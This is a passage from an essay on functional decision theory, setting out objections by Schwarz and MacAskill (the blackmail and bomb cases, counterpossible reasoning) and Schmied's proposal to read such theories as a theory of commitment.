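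Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a person inclined to take both boxes will find the second one empty 99 times in 100. Both comparisons are correct. Someone who builds an agent or brings up a child should care about the situations it will face, so the average matters more to her. But Schwarz can accept this, as Parfit accepted that some irrational dispositions are worth having, and still think the traveller in town has no reason to pay.

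He also suggests building agents that cooperate by changing what they want. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 2 and lowers the other's by 4, so a causal agent cooperates if she cares about the other's payoff more than half as much as her own. She needs no copy or predictor, but a selfish opponent can exploit her, whereas a functional agent defects against somebody who will defect regardless.

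Concern for others may also explain why many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares find this pattern puzzling, but suggest that the moral overtones of cheating one's rescuer may influence people. If so, those who would pay may not want to cheat her, and causal theory can approve of paying for that reason.

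### Blackmail and the bomb

The same reasoning that leads an agent to keep promises can lead her to resist threats even when resisting does her great harm. In one of Schwarz's cases, a man can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Functional decision theory tells him to refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz finds this insane, because the man has already received the threat and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

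Whether a functional agent pays depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse. Suppose exposure would cost the man $100,000. If she threatens one refuser in a thousand, a policy of refusing costs him $100 on average and a policy of paying costs at most $1, so he pays. He refuses only if she threatens fewer than about one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz's example is therefore unusual but consistent, and he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

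*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme case. A person must take one of two open boxes, and the left one contains a live bomb that will burn her to death. In a later version, the right box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A predictor, long dead, put the live bomb in the left box only if he expected her to take the right box. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

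A policy of taking the left box almost always saves her the cleaning, and its chance of killing her is one in a trillion trillion. Unless she considers death more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, functional decision theory recommends following this policy even though she can see the bomb. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls guaranteed payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

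Defenders answer that if she is the sort of person who takes the left box, she should almost never expect to see the bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that critics overlook the dependence between the agent's choice and the prediction. That dependence explains why the policy is good on average, but it does not help the person in the story, who knows that the unlikely error has happened.

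Others point out that MacAskill's predictor worked by simulating the agent, so when she sees the bomb, she may be the simulation, and her choice may benefit the real person. But a purely selfish agent might not care what happens to the real person, and the case is just as troubling if the predictor used some other method.

The traveller who pays after his rescue from the desert keeps his side of an exchange that has left both him and the driver better off, whereas nobody benefits if the last person in the universe burns in the bomb case. This difference matters for cooperation. Gauthier's revised test would let her take the right box and would still require the traveller to pay. One can therefore reject functional decision theory because of the bomb without rejecting every argument for keeping unenforced promises.

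### What if the procedure had a different output?

A functional agent has to consider what would happen if her procedure gave an output that it does not actually give. For a fixed procedure and input, this is like asking what would happen if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal theory. Their formula requires a diagram of what depends on what, and they know of no general method for constructing one.

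Schwarz explains why this is more than a missing detail. Mathematicians suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who reasons this way can conclude that taking both boxes would leave the second box empty and also that it would leave it full. He adds that her probabilities may become inconsistent if she keeps her belief in arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it.

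Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. People can also think about what others would have predicted if they had been going to act differently. The comparison with a conjecture is apt while the agent is deliberating, because she does not yet know what her procedure will output. But the comparison shows only that people can reason about such things, not which answers are right.

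This matters a great deal when two agents' procedures are merely similar, but hardly at all when the agents are exact copies, since exact copies always give the same output. Schwarz gives the example of a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather be miserable than never have existed. He follows functional decision theory, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed it too. He reasons that if the procedure's output had been not to have children, he would probably not exist, so he has children and is miserable.

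A reader of Schwarz's essay objected that the story is incoherent because the man's grandfather and all his earlier ancestors would have needed the same reason to have children, and the chain has to start somewhere. Schwarz answered that the resemblance between father and son need only be probable, so the story is possible.

He also asks why the agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of person who makes a certain choice. This is an ordinary supposition about one person and involves no false mathematics. It would still give the traveller a reason to pay, since the driver's prediction depends on what kind of person the traveller is. But it would seem to leave an independent copy's choice unchanged, just as it leaves the father's unchanged, so an agent who reasoned this way would lose her reason to cooperate with the copy.

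### Reading the theories as theories of commitment

Much of the work on functional and updateless theories has appeared on LessWrong, a web forum. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) suggests treating these theories as "commitment theory" rather than as rivals to causal and evidential theory. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how people should bind their future selves, even to choices that are irrational according to decision theory.

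The proposal centres on what Schmied calls the great commitment, a resolution always to do what it would have been good to precommit to. Someone who has made the commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes the box with the bomb. She does not have to claim that her choice changes the past or that it is rational when she makes it.

Schmied considers it a tautology that this commitment is beneficial. That seems too strong, because people may commit themselves before they understand what they are committing to, and a causal agent has no reason to honour predictions made before he committed to anything. Schmied replies to the second point that hardly anyone has studied a person closely enough to tell the two kinds of agent apart, so it makes little practical difference when the commitment began.

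People may not be able to make such a commitment. Schmied compares it to telling oneself to get up early, which sometimes works, and says that only evidence can settle whether a resolution could hold when someone's life is at stake. The man in Kavka's example failed to form a useful intention even though he had only a day's illness to fear.

One commenter objected to the proposal from the other side, not wanting to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational when a simpler account, on which they just do what is rational, might still be available. Schmied agrees that the proposal fails as a complete account, because it avoids metaphysical questions that must eventually be answered, but recommends it as a starting point for people who find functional decision theory absurd.

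The two readings differ on what someone should do if he has not yet made the commitment. Suppose the driver takes a traveller to town, wrongly believing that he means to pay, and the traveller first hears of the great commitment once he is there. Under functional decision theory, he should pay her. On Schmied's reading, he might resolve to pay the next driver, but he breaks no commitment by keeping his $1,000.
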